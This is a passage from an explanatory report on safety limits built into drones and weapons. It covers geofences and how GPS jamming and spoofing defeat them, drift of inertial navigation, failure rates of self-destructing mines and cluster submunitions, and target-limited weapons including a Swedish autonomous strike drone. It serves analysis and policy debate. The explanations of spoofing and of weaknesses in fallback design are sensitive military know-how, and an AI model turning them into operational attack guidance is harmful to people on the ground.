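Safeguard draws two more lines around each forbidden zone. When the drone crosses the outer line, Safeguard warns the autopilot, which can still steer away. If the drone crosses the inner line, Safeguard treats the autopilot as failed and triggers a separate mechanism, which may cut power to the motors or open a parachute. The inner line is as far from the zone as the drone could travel after the mechanism is triggered. Both lines move outwards as the drone speeds up.

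That distance depends heavily on how the flight is ended. A drone that loses power at 20 m/s and a height of 100 m falls for about 4.5 seconds and, if air resistance is ignored, lands 90 m ahead. Under a parachute that sinks at 5 m/s, it would take 20 seconds to land and drift 200 m in a 10 m/s wind. Both methods can therefore need more room than the 70 m of an ordinary stop. Young and colleagues had not yet decided how to allow for wind. Their ideas included assuming the worst wind in the forecast and forbidding take-off above a certain wind speed.

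The team tested Safeguard at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. They first flew a drone back and forth across the edge of a permitted area with Safeguard disconnected from the controls. On those flights, it raised no false alarms and missed no crossings. Next, they sent a drone along a street at 8 m/s towards a forbidden zone above a junction. The warning made the drone stop and back away. The autopilot tried twice more to follow its flight plan, at lower speed, and had to retreat each time. Finally, they simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warning. Safeguard's second signal then made the drone land before it reached the zone.

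Young and colleagues used mathematical proof to check the software that detects violations, and found some awkward polygon shapes that ordinary testing might have missed. They also gave Safeguard a second source of position, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground, because they did not consider satellite navigation reliable enough on its own. Such a network suits a city or an airfield, but would not be available to a drone flying hundreds of kilometres into hostile territory.

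### DJI's no-fly zones

In 2013 the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, introduced what became the best-known geofence. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones and would not fly into them (Fortune, 2015). Unlike Safeguard, this geofence relied on the drone's ordinary satellite receiver, and DJI decided what was on the map.

On 13 January 2025, DJI removed these hard blocks in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would show official FAA maps instead of DJI's own, and the former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". Pilots now receive an alert but can continue flying. According to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, the company had made the same change in Britain, Belgium, France and Germany a year earlier and was extending it to the rest of the EU.

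DJI defended the decision by calling the system a voluntary tool for education, not enforcement. This is a reasonable argument, since aviation authorities make the rules and a manufacturer's map can be wrong or out of date. But DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) points out that the change places full responsibility on the operator. That works only if an operator sees the alert and can still steer, so a warning zone does not limit a drone that has lost its radio link.

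The episode also shows how easily the company that controls a software geofence can remove it. DJI needed neither new hardware nor anyone's consent to change the limits on its drones.

### How jamming and spoofing work

A satellite navigation receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. The delays give the distances, and normally only one position on or near the earth fits them all. The timing must be precise, because an error of one millionth of a second changes a distance by 300 metres. The signals are very faint after travelling about 20,000 km, which makes them easy to drown out or imitate.

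A jammer transmits noise on the satellites' frequencies, so the receiver can no longer pick out their signals and reports a poor position or none. The geofence then has no reliable position to check, but the computer can at least detect when the position is missing and apply a rule for that case.

A spoofer transmits imitations of the satellite signals. If the receiver locks on to the imitations, the spoofer can change their timing to move the position that the receiver calculates. The receiver reports this false position as it would a true one, and the geofence checks it in the usual way.

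Suppose a drone hovers 500 m from a fence, and a spoofer makes its reported position drift away from the fence at 5 m/s. The autopilot tries to hold position, so it flies the drone towards the fence at the same speed. After 100 seconds the drone crosses the real boundary, while the computer still calculates a distance of 500 m. A buffer of 75 m, or even 400 m, would not prevent this.

Spoofing can also be cruder than this, and the cruder kind is often enough. *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), a study by the American conflict-data non-profit C4ADS, distinguishes deception, which misleads both the receiver and its user, from spoofing that feeds the receiver obviously false or blank data.

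### The Texas tests of 2012

Researchers at the University of Texas were the first to show publicly that spoofing could take over a drone. In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, they tested their spoofer at White Sands Missile Range on a Hornet Mini, a ten-pound drone. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that the drone was hovering about 60 feet up when the spoofer, 620 metres away, captured its receiver. As the spoofer shifted the reported position, the drone flew in the opposite direction to compensate. A safety pilot stood by to stop it from drifting out of control.

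The drone had inertial sensors and an altimeter as well as GPS, and its software did not use the height that GPS reported. But the software did use the vertical speed from GPS to predict height between altimeter readings, so the team could force the drone to descend by faking a climb in the GPS data. The extra sensors did not prevent this, because the software combined all the sensor data without first checking whether any of it was inconsistent with the rest.

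The researchers achieved only short-term control. They judged that spoofing could easily make a drone crash, but that steering it precisely was difficult because the attacker has to know its true position to within metres at all times. They estimated that more than 100 academics worldwide could build such a spoofer with a year's work. By 2019, an author at C4ADS could buy the parts for a simple GPS spoofer for less than $350.

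### Airports near the Kremlin

From 2016, phones near the Kremlin began to show false positions. C4ADS found that fitness trackers in central Moscow appeared to jump to the runways of Vnukovo and Sheremetyevo airports. Between February 2016 and November 2018, it also counted 9,883 cases in which a ship's navigation system showed the ship at an airport. These cases affected 1,311 ships around Russia and Crimea and off Syria. Many coincided with visits by President Vladimir Putin or occurred near government residences.

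Commercial drones carried geofences around airports, so a drone that spoofing made appear to be over a runway would land at once or try to leave the area. C4ADS concluded that its findings support earlier reports that the spoofing was meant to trigger these geofences. If so, whoever ran the transmitters used a safety feature to defend against drones without having to break into them.

A simple speed check could have exposed the false position. Vnukovo is about 20 km outside Moscow, and a drone at 20 m/s needs almost 17 minutes to fly that far, so it could not have arrived in a second. But a drone that detects spoofing still has the same problem as a jammed one, because it doesn't know its true position and must rely on something other than satellite navigation.

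DJI's change of policy unintentionally means that where drones only warn about airports, a false signal placing them at one no longer makes them land, though it can still interfere with their steering.

### Armed drones in the wrong country

Since 2025, armed drones from the war in Ukraine have repeatedly come down in countries they were apparently not meant to attack. The firmest official explanation comes from Finland, where four Ukrainian drones carrying explosives were found in March and April 2026. *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (Lehto, 2026) reported in September that, after an investigation, the authorities had concluded that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, threw the drones off a course towards Russia. Nobody was hurt, and the prosecutor found no grounds for criminal charges.

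Finland's military intelligence chief, Pekka Turunen, had told AFP (2026) in January that the risk of drones drifting into the country was rising.

According to DW, police identified the drone that came down near Kouvola as an AN-196, a long-range type also known as the Liutyi. DroneXL (2026) describes its guidance as inertial navigation with satellite corrections and calls this one of the more resilient systems available. That may be true, but jamming removes the satellite corrections. The role of the weather also makes sense if the drones were partly steering by compass and airspeed, because an aircraft that holds its heading in an unnoticed 10 m/s crosswind drifts 36 km in an hour.

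Other cases are less certain. On 25 March 2026, a drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station while Ukraine was attacking the Russian port of Ust-Luga, less than 50 km away. ERR News' *EDF commander* quotes the head of Estonia's armed forces saying that day that Russian electronic warfare had probably diverted some of the drones. The official inquiry could not confirm this. The explosion left too little of the drone to establish even where it came from, according to ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident*. Estonia's security service had also blamed GPS jamming for a drone that exploded in a field in August 2025, but ERR News' *Suspected Ukrainian combat drone parts found in Estonian field* describes this as a very preliminary view.

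In May 2026, two drones hit an oil depot in Rezekne, Latvia, and damaged four empty tanks. Latvian officials thought jamming might have disoriented the drones, according to The Media Line's *Drones That Hit Oil Facility in Latvia Likely Misdirected From Ukraine*. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports a Ukrainian official's stronger claim that Russia was spoofing the drones to make them strike Baltic countries. Spoofing may well have pushed the drones off course, but steering them into a particular depot would be far harder, given how much the Texas team needed to know about a drone's true position.

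Ukrainian jamming has the same effect on Russian drones. Two Russian Gerbera drones crashed in Lithuania in July 2025, and the Latvian news site Jauns reports that investigators blamed Ukrainian electronic warfare. *Intensified Russia’s UAV attacks against Ukraine have led to an increase*, from Lithuania's intelligence service VSD, adds that one carried an explosive charge and a navigation system with extra resistance to interference.

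A stored map of national borders might not have kept any of these drones out, because each drone's computer would have checked the map using a position that was missing, drifting or false.

### How fast an inertial estimate drifts

When satellite signals disappear, a drone can estimate its position from its own movements. Accelerometers measure acceleration, and the computer adds it up once to get speed and again to get distance. Any error adds up in the same way. If an accelerometer always reads too high by a small amount $b$, the position error after time $t$ is

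$$\Delta x = \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2.$$

Take a bias of one thousandth of $g$, or 0.0098 m/s². The error is about 18 m after one minute and about 1.8 km after ten. If the drone has 500 m to spare beyond its ordinary buffer, the error uses it up in

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 500}{0.0098}} \approx 319 \text{ s},$$

or a little over five minutes. A sensor ten times better would extend this only to about 17 minutes, because the time grows with the square root of the improvement.

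This model leaves out several things, some of which increase the error. The drone also needs gyroscopes to determine which way is down. If a gyroscope drifts by 10 degrees per hour and nothing corrects it, the computer counts a growing part of gravity as forward acceleration. The resulting position error grows with the cube of time, from about 17 m after one minute to about 17 km after ten, and would use up the 500 m in three minutes. An error of 0.5 m/s in the starting speed adds 300 m in ten minutes. Vibration and temperature changes can also alter the bias during the flight.

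A good navigation system slows the drift by estimating the bias while satellite signals are still available and subtracting it once they are lost. A compass, an airspeed sensor or a camera that measures movement over the ground can slow the drift further. On flights of an hour or more, the direction of gravity changes noticeably as the drone moves over the curved earth, which keeps some errors from growing without limit.

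### Remedies and their blind spots

Shepard and colleagues wrote in 2012 that no defence against spoofing was foolproof, and that proposals for signing civilian GPS signals were years from use. Europe's Galileo satellites now offer such a service, which became operational in July 2025. It adds a cryptographic signature to the data in each signal, so a spoofer cannot invent convincing data. However, a receiver works out its position from when signals arrive as well as from what they contain, so a transmitter that records genuine signals and repeats them late can still cause errors. Signatures also do not protect against jamming.

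Antenna arrays partly protect against both jamming and spoofing. By combining signals from several antennas, a receiver can reduce its sensitivity in the direction of an unwanted transmitter. It can also detect spoofing when all the satellite signals seem to come from the same direction, because real satellites are spread across the sky. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so if an array weakens a jammer's signal a hundredfold, the jammer has to be ten times closer to have the same effect. C4ADS calculated that spoofing signals from Russia's Khmeimim airbase in Syria would be 500 times as strong as the real ones for aircraft flying nearby, so they would still be five times as strong after a hundredfold reduction. An array of four antennas can cancel signals from at most three directions at once, so an enemy can respond with more transmitters.

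The Gerbera with the resistant navigation system shows that such protection can fail in service, but one stray drone isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. LRT (2026) puts Russian drone attacks at around 6,000 by July 2025, and most of those drones never came near Lithuania.

A consistency check compares the satellite position with the inertial estimate and rejects the satellite position if the two differ by more than their normal errors. This catches a sudden jump to an airport. It is much weaker against a false signal that drifts slowly, because the inertial estimate is also uncertain. With the bias in the example, a difference of 1.8 km after ten minutes could come from an attack or just from a poor accelerometer. If the software has been using the false signal to correct the inertial sensors, the two positions may not differ at all.

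The remaining approach is to match camera images of the ground to stored aerial photographs, or to measure the height of the terrain beneath the drone and find the same profile on a map. Neither method needs an outside radio signal, so jamming and spoofing of satellite signals do not affect them. Their accuracy depends on the landscape. If height is measured to within 3 m, terrain matching fixes the position to about 30 m on a 10% slope but only to about 300 m on a 1% slope. The sea has no useful slope or landmarks, so losing satellite navigation is especially serious over the Gulf of Finland.

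Finding a match gets harder the longer the drone flies without satellites. The drone in the example has to search only 18 m in each direction after one minute, but 1.8 km after ten, an area 10,000 times as large, with many more fields and roofs that look alike. Snow, darkness or bomb damage can also make the right place hard to recognize. Many image matchers are neural networks, so a geofence that relies on one is hard to check for the same reason the taxiing aircraft's perception was.

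### What to do when the position is lost

Any of these remedies can fail, so designers have to decide in advance whether the drone will then continue, land, return or destroy itself.

A drone can sensibly continue for as long as its drift stays within the margin. With 319 seconds available, a drone flying at 20 m/s can cover 6.4 km, enough to cross a jammed area five kilometres wide and pick up satellite signals on the far side. An enemy who knows the time limit can place jammers so that the drone is still being jammed when the time runs out. The National Land Survey of Finland has recommended a real-time service that shows whether positioning signals are available, which would at least help civilian operators plan around known disruptions.

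A drone can land without knowing its position because it needs only a rough idea of its height. Landing this way is usually harmless over a field but not over a motorway, and over hostile territory it gives the enemy the drone.

Returning home is a good response to a broken radio link but a poor one to a lost position, because the drone needs to know where it is to get back. Iran claimed to have exploited this dependence in December 2011, when it captured an American surveillance drone. According to an Iranian engineer, its forces jammed the radio link, which made the drone head for its base by GPS, and then fed it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran. Shepard and colleagues consider the claim highly questionable, since the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing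 of UAV* also treats it as unproven. Even so, if a drone relies on civilian signals, an attacker could plausibly trigger its return home by jamming and then divert it by spoofing.

Self-destruction keeps the drone out of enemy hands, but it lets anyone who can jam the drone destroy it. An interceptor that self-destructs when its link breaks has the same weakness. Self-destruction also drops debris on whatever is below when the drone cannot determine which country it is over.

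Designers could make the fallback unpredictable, for example by choosing it at random. An enemy would find this harder to exploit, but people on the ground and the authorities who approve the drone would be less willing to accept it. A better option is to make the fallback harder to trigger, by waiting until the position has been missing for some time or until two independent sources agree that something is wrong. But at 20 m/s, each second of waiting adds 20 m to the buffer, so a ten-second wait increases a 75 m buffer to 275 m.

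An armed drone can be dangerous even after it comes down in a safe place. The one that crashed near Kouvola still had its unexploded warhead attached, and Finnish police had to destroy it in a controlled detonation.

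## Mines and submunitions that switch themselves off

Finnish police could destroy the warhead near Kouvola because someone had found the drone. Armies hide mines and often leave before the danger has passed, so a mine needs a way to become harmless by itself. This is probably the onboard limit with the longest record, because international law has required it of some weapons since 1907 and clearance teams have counted many devices that failed to become harmless.

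The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 dealt mainly with sea mines that explode when a ship touches them. According to the US State Department's text of the first article, a drifting mine must become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo when it has missed. Only the drifting mine needs a timer, because the other two must disarm as soon as they stop doing what their user intended.

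*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history, concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since, although it influenced customary law. The convention's wording covers only contact mines, not modern ones that react to a ship's magnetic field or noise.

### A timer and a flat battery

American scatterable mines, which aircraft or artillery spread over the ground, combine a self-destruct timer with self-deactivation by a battery that runs flat. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives the sequence, mostly from an Army field manual:

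1. At launch, the mine receives a physical signal, such as spin, and an electronic one, which also sets the self-destruct time.
2. After a delay that lets it come to rest, the mine tests its own circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail this test and blow up at once.
3. The mine stays live until something triggers it or its time runs out. Most types offer a choice of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days.
4. It blows up when 80 to 100% of that time has passed, so a four-hour mine may explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes.
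5. If it fails to blow up, its battery dies within 120 days.

Self-destruction, like the destruction of a stray rocket, depends on several parts working at the right moment. Self-deactivation does not, because an electronic fuze without current can neither sense a target nor fire the detonator. Some faults that prevent self-destruction, such as a dead battery, also disarm the mine early. However, self-deactivation protects people only from mines that need electricity, which excludes simple mines set off by the pressure of a foot.

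### The standard of 1996

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), or Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, set a numerical standard for these mechanisms. The standard applies to all anti-personnel mines that an army delivers from a distance and to those it lays by hand outside fenced areas. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 mines may therefore leave up to 1,000 live ones on day 30 and up to ten on day 120.

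The share still live after 120 days is

$$P(\text{live}) = P(\text{self-destruct fails}) \times P(\text{battery lasts} \mid \text{self-destruct fails}).$$

If the self-destruct fails in 10% of mines, the battery may outlast the 120 days in only 1% of those mines. This equals a 1% battery failure rate across all the mines only if the two failures are independent.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 mines have batteries that last too long. If these are spread evenly, about ten will be in mines that failed to self-destruct, and the army just meets the standard. If all 100 are in such mines, 100 mines stay live, ten times the limit. This could happen if a clock that never starts also draws less current, making the battery last longer. Faults that stop self-destruction but also drain the battery make the combination safer than multiplying the two failure rates suggests. Testing the timers and batteries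 on separate samples can't distinguish these cases. Engineers have to collect mines that failed to self-destruct and check whether they are dead after 120 days.

The protocol lets an army omit both mechanisms if it lays the mines by hand inside a marked and fenced area, posts soldiers to monitor it, and clears the mines before leaving. External oversight can therefore replace the onboard limit. However, an army that loses the area to an enemy attack no longer has to meet these conditions, so the mines it leaves behind may be unguarded and lack timers.

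The rules for anti-vehicle mines are looser. The protocol requires such mechanisms on these mines only "to the extent feasible" when they are delivered from a distance, and it sets no maximum failure rate for them.

### American mines in tests and in Kuwait

The US Department of Defense told GAO that its mines self-destruct 99.99% of the time and that self-deactivation works more than 99.999% of the time. It had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and none was live afterwards. If the tests were independent, these results imply with 95% confidence that fewer than one mine in about 22,000 stays live under those conditions.

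In a January 2020 statement, the Department of Defense gave a figure that is harder to support, a 6 in 1 million chance of a mine being active after its set period. To establish that by testing alone, testers would need about half a million mines without a failure. The figure also doesn't match the earlier pair of rates, which multiply to one in a billion. Perhaps the 99.999% already described both mechanisms together. In that case, six in every 100 mines that failed to self-destruct would stay live, and the backup alone would be far less reliable than 99.999%.

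American forces reported using 117,634 mines with timers in the 1991 Gulf War. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 should have been left. Conventional Munitions Systems, a company that Kuwait hired to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, reported finding 1,977 there.

| Type of mine | Used in the whole war | Found in one sector |
|---|---|---|
| Gator, anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 |
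| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 |
| ADAM, anti-personnel | 432 | 185 |
| RAAM, anti-tank | 432 | 746 |
| Total | 117,634 | 1,977 |

At least one number in the RAAM row must be wrong, since the company reported more of these mines than American forces said they had fired. The company may have misidentified some, or the forces may have fired more than they recorded. Excluding that row, the company's count is still 1,231 mines, about 100 times the expected total for the entire war.

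In its reply, the Department of Defense accused GAO of making assertions and speculating. It questioned the company's identifications but offered no other count. The company's count is worth taking seriously, partly because about 150 of its staff were retired American military bomb-disposal experts. Kuwait paid by the area cleared, so the company gained nothing by inflating its totals. The department's own mine programme manager visited in 1992 and considered the company's records thorough and accurate.

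Part of the disagreement may be about which mines to count. In Gator tests, 3% of the anti-tank mines and 5% of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing never armed. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gators dropped in the Gulf War would never have armed. Such mines presumably never self-destruct, but the protocol's limits cover only activated mines, and the 99.99% figure may also cover only those. In its own field manual, the Army warned soldiers of a higher failure rate than the department's figure implies. It said 2 to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct, which would mean between 2,400 and 5,900 failures in the war.

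The count also does not measure how well the batteries worked. The company treated every mine as dangerous, and GAO reports no test of whether the duds could still work as mines. Some of the company's staff thought they had seen Gators explode without any trigger more than a year after the war, possibly because of the desert heat. If they were right, a flat battery had not made those mines safe, because it leaves the explosive in place.

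In a later test of another scatterable system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way. Of these, 24 had never armed and only one was a dud that could still explode. The rate of live mines can therefore be much lower than the overall failure rate, but one in 564 is still about 18 times the self-destruct failure rate the department claimed.

A working timer also helps people only if they know when it started. An Army report found that the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without recording or reporting them, and ground units later drove into the minefields without knowing they were there. Disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching a Gator dud, the longest timer setting plus about 50 percent.

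### The M85 in southern Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli submunition, a bomblet that an artillery shell releases in the air with 48 others. It should explode when it hits the ground. If the impact doesn't set it off, a slow-burning fuse that lights as the bomblet arms should do so about 15 seconds later. Unlike the American mines, the M85 has no battery that would disarm it by running down. Its maker claimed that fewer than 1% fail to explode, according to Ynetnews. British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%.

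King, Dullum and Østern checked this claim in *M85* (2007), a study for Norwegian People's Aid, at sites that Israel had shelled in 2006. They used the empty shells and shell parts on the ground to work out how many bomblets had fallen, and compared this with the number of duds. Three sites gave firm results: 19 duds from at most 196 bomblets, 17 from 147, and 6 from 49. In total, 42 out of 392 were duds, or almost 11%. At the maker's rate, there should have been no more than four.

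The sample is small, and King and colleagues admit that it favours sites with duds, because nobody reports a site where every bomblet exploded. This bias can't reconcile the sample with the maker's figure, because if bomblets fail independently at a rate of 1%, the chance that a shell leaves six or more duds is about one in 100,000. The bias would also be slight if the true rate were near 10%, since fewer than 1% of shells would then leave no duds. It could matter more if the rate varied widely between shells. A clearance group estimated a dud rate of only 1.5 to 3% at another site, although it expected a full search to find more duds.

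### Why the tests looked better

In 2006, Norwegian testers fired 9,408 M85 bomblets onto flat, hard gravel, and 104 of them, or 1.1%, failed to explode. The impact set off almost every bomblet, so the self-destruct mechanism was tested only in the 35 that armed and then failed on impact. It worked in 26 of those, or 74%, but with so few cases its true reliability could be anywhere from about 57% to 88%. The other nine were duds. The remaining 95 duds had never armed, so their self-destruct mechanism could not work. Without the mechanism, the testers would have counted 130 duds instead of 104.

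In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that opened normally were fully armed, so both the impact mechanism and the backup had failed in roughly 5% of all bomblets. In Norway, both had failed in 0.1%. If the backup had been as reliable in Lebanon as in Norway, about a fifth of all bomblets would have had to fail on impact, even though much of the ground was stony and hard. It seems more likely that the two mechanisms often failed together, because they share a detonator and a faulty detonator disables both.

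Many M85s failed to arm because they were damaged on the way down. The bomblets are stacked inside a spinning shell, and as they leave it, one can crush part of its neighbour's fuze. Others collide or are hit by fragments from an early explosion. More propellant makes the shell spin faster, which puts more strain on the bomblets. With the strongest propellant charge in the Norwegian tests, the failure rate rose to 1.5%. Some guns, including Israeli ones, can use an even stronger charge.

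Terrain probably explains more of the gap in Kuwait than in Lebanon. Soft sand can smother or bury mines, and the Marines found that the sand kept shifting. Between 5 and 15% of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges, and some break on concrete. Conditions in Lebanon were fairly good, although bomblets can get caught in olive trees by the ribbons that steady their fall.

Age and storage probably mattered little there, because the M85s dated from 1990 and Israel had stored them well. Older stocks may be less reliable, since slow-burning fuses deteriorate with time.

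Tired or hurried gun crews also make mistakes that testers avoid. If a crew sets a shell's fuze wrongly, the shell may open too low or hit the ground unopened. King and colleagues excluded these shells from their failure rates because they wanted to judge the bomblet alone. At one site, three of these shells had left 43 duds out of 147 bomblets, and those duds are as dangerous to a farmer as any others.

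### Do timers make these weapons acceptable?

The United States argues that mines with timers let outnumbered troops block or divert an enemy without endangering civilians for decades afterward. In a December 2025 memo, the Pentagon said that mines that both self-destruct and self-deactivate pose no long-term hazard.

Even pessimistic figures support part of this argument. Suppose 5% of mines with a 15-day timer fail to self-destruct and stay live until their batteries die after 120 days. The average mine would be live for about 20 days. If a mine without a timer stays live for 30 years, that is more than 500 times as long.

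Amnesty International USA objects that mines with timers are "equally indiscriminate", because the victim sets them off. This is true however well the timer works, since an anti-personnel mine reacts the same way to a child as to a soldier until its time runs out. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 therefore prohibits anti-personnel mines with or without timers, but it doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines.

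For submunitions, the more important issue was how many were fired. Israel fired about four million bomblets of all types into Lebanon, so even a 1% failure rate would have left some 40,000 duds. Before the negotiations on the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, several governments wanted to exempt submunitions with self-destruct mechanisms. The negotiators rejected that exemption. According to a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid, the M85 study informed the talks. The convention does permit weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, seeks a single target, and has both electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation.

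The argument has resumed since Lithuania gave notice in 2024 that it would leave the convention. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release*, which accompanies a new edition of the M85 study, rejects the claim that any submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. It adds that complex self-destruct mechanisms can make duds less predictable and so more dangerous to clear.

### Withdrawals and new use in 2025 and 2026

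American policy has changed repeatedly. The 2020 policy allowed mines with timers anywhere in the world. In June 2022, the Biden administration restricted anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*, but in late 2024 the administration agreed to supply some to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the restriction and asked for a new policy within 90 days, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that Hegseth's memo lets regional commanders decide where and when to use mines with timers.

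In March 2026, photographs from a village near the Iranian city of Shiraz appeared to show Gator anti-tank mines, the type that American aircraft dropped in 1991. Iranian state television said the mines had killed several people. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* reports that US Central Command declined to comment and that CBS could not verify the images. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned that the self-destruct mechanism was itself dangerous because a mine could explode without warning beside someone unaware of it. A mine that relies on its battery running flat avoids this risk but stays live for much longer. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor also concludes that American forces may have used Gators in or near populated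 areas.

Five countries near Russia have left the Mine Ban Treaty, the first members to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that they cited the "security situation in our region". Poland plans to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). All five remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so any anti-personnel mines they use outside fenced areas must still meet its 30-day and 120-day limits.

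Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the Mine Ban Treaty during its war with Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) describes this as unlawful and reports that Ukraine has since made and used new anti-personnel mines, including types delivered by drone. Some of the new mines are 3D-printed. Russian forces have also scattered mines from small drones around Kherson. Amended Protocol II counts a mine dropped from an aircraft as remotely delivered, so anti-personnel mines dropped by drones need both a self-destruct mechanism and a battery or similar part that runs out. The limit of one live mine in 1,000 is as strict as NASA's requirement for rocket termination systems. Proving it by testing alone would again take about 3,000 successes in a row, which would be difficult for a wartime workshop that keeps changing its design.

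## Weapons limited to a place, a time and a type of target

A timer limits how long a mine stays dangerous, but not who sets it off. Weapons that find their own target after release therefore usually combine limits on place and time with a target profile, and attack only when their sensor readings match that profile. Even a landmine has one. A 2019 discussion paper by Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, gives the examples of an anti-personnel mine that reacts to a pressure of more than 10 kg and an anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kg.

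### CAPTOR, Harpy and Brimstone

CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was an American naval mine that entered service in 1979. It was anchored in deep water and listened for submarines. When a sound matched its profile, it released a homing torpedo, but ships could pass overhead without setting it off. The anchor and the torpedo's fuel physically limited where it could strike. If no submarine came, the mine stayed active until its battery ran down, possibly for months. It then became inert, although the torpedo and its explosive stayed on the seabed.

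Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a small propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead. It circles until it picks up a radar signal of a type stored in its memory, then dives at the transmitter. Its fuel limits it only loosely. The original version could fly about 500 km at roughly 185 km/h, or for 2.7 hours. A circle with a 500 km radius covers some 785,000 square kilometres, an area larger than France, so the search area that people program in is the main limit on where it can attack. If no suitable radar transmits, the original Harpy destroys itself.

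Brimstone is a British missile that aircraft fire at armoured vehicles. The original version uses a radar in its nose to compare echoes from the ground with stored patterns. Before launch, people set the type of vehicle and the area in which the missile may search. The missile ignores anything it passes on the way to that area, and destroys itself if it finds no match. Its rocket motor also limits it to a short flight. The original range was about 12 km, which takes about 35 seconds to cover at the speed of sound.

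| Weapon | Physical limits | Limits in electronics or software | If nothing matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR | Anchor, battery, torpedo's fuel | Sound of a submarine | Listens until the battery is flat |
| Harpy | Fuel | Search area, type of radar signal | Destroys itself |
| Brimstone | Rocket motor | Search area, type of vehicle | Destroys itself |

All of these weapons have an easy fallback, which is not to attack. Self-destruction can fail, as it did in many mines and submunitions, but an unused missile in an empty field is a smaller problem than a rocket over a town. It is harder to establish whether a target is there. The last column covers cases where nothing matches the target profile, which are not always the same as cases where there is no real target.

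### The Swedish test of January 2026

In January 2026, a drone in ALMA, a Swedish weapons programme run by BAE Systems Bofors, searched for vehicles, chose one and bombed it. Scaleout, a Swedish startup, supplied the recognition software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other targets, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds, and people had set its parameters beforehand. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn, and that BAE's press release leaves out the strike.

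Press accounts differ on whether the drone had a radio link. Tom's Hardware reports that it completed the mission without needing communication, with "zero external comms" in the headline. Amir reports a continuous connection, with a pilot on standby. The link was probably live, because Tom's Hardware also describes the pilot as a failsafe, and a pilot can't take over a drone without a link. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* claims only that the drone did not rely on continuous radio links, which would be true even if the link was open, as long as the software didn't use it. The test therefore showed that onboard software could select a target without help, but not what happens when nobody can intervene.

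The published accounts also don't establish which drone flew the mission. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (February 2026) describes a strike demonstration at Karlskoga with a drone called the Airolit S1. The season and the sequence of tasks match the ALMA test, and Bofors is based in Karlskoga. But Scaleout lists a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as targets, with no engineering vehicle, and does not mention ALMA. Tom's Hardware treats the two demonstrations as separate. They may have been two flights at the same event.

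Scaleout explains in some detail how the Airolit S1 worked:

1. A small neural network, the detector, examines about 30 camera images per second. It draws a box around each object and gives it a class, such as "radar vehicle", and a confidence score.
2. The software calculates the distance to the object from the size of the box and the known size of that type of vehicle. It then places the object on a map.
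3. A formula scores all the detected objects, apparently by their class, how often the camera has seen them and the detector's confidence.
4. The drone flies towards the object with the highest score. If the camera loses it, the drone heads for its last known position and keeps looking.
5. Once the detector finds the target again with enough confidence, a conventional controller steers the drone to it.

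The limit on the type of target depends entirely on the detector, which is the only learned component. Engineers can inspect the scoring formula and the steering controller line by line, and a monitor like the one that guards an F-16 could check the drone's movements.

Scaleout also describes a simpler mission in which the drone scans an area and returns, but gives no rule for an armed drone that finds nothing. If the detector mistakes a snow-covered tractor for a launcher and lists no other objects, the tractor will rank first unless a minimum score excludes it.

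### Why a target limit depends on perception

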